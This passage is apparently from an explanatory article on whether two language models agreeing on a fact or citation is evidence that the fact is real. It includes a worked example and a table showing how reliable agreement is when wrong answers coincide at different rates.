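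The low rate for titles from a single model is partly due to wording. A slightly garbled title of a real paper could count as a hallucination, and two models will rarely garble it in the same way. More than half of the supposed hallucinations were near matches of this kind, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 near matches, it found 71 were real. The typical confirmed work from each model also had at least 359 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical work in these fields, so the test gives little evidence about papers that few people cite.

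We can estimate what agreement is worth for rarer facts. Suppose two models answer 100 questions and each gets 20 right. Both are right on 15, only one is right on 10, and both are wrong on 75. The value of agreement then depends on how often two wrong answers match:

| Chance that two wrong answers match | Questions on which the models agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the average in Li's test of rare facts | 16.5 | 91% |
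| 23%, as in the Hemmelrik example | 32 | 47% |
| 60%, as on the HELM exam questions | 60 | 25% |

Two models that agree on a museum's founding year are probably right, but agreement is much weaker evidence for a birthplace that anyone might guess from the person's name. If the models' guesses match 60% of the time, an answer they share is hardly more likely to be correct than an answer from one model that is right 20% of the time.

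In the first row, one model alone gives 80 wrong answers. Accepting only answers that both models give would cut this to between one and two. It would also reject 5 of the 20 facts that the first model knew, because the second did not know them. These would probably be among the rarest facts, since a fact mentioned often is more likely to be in both models.
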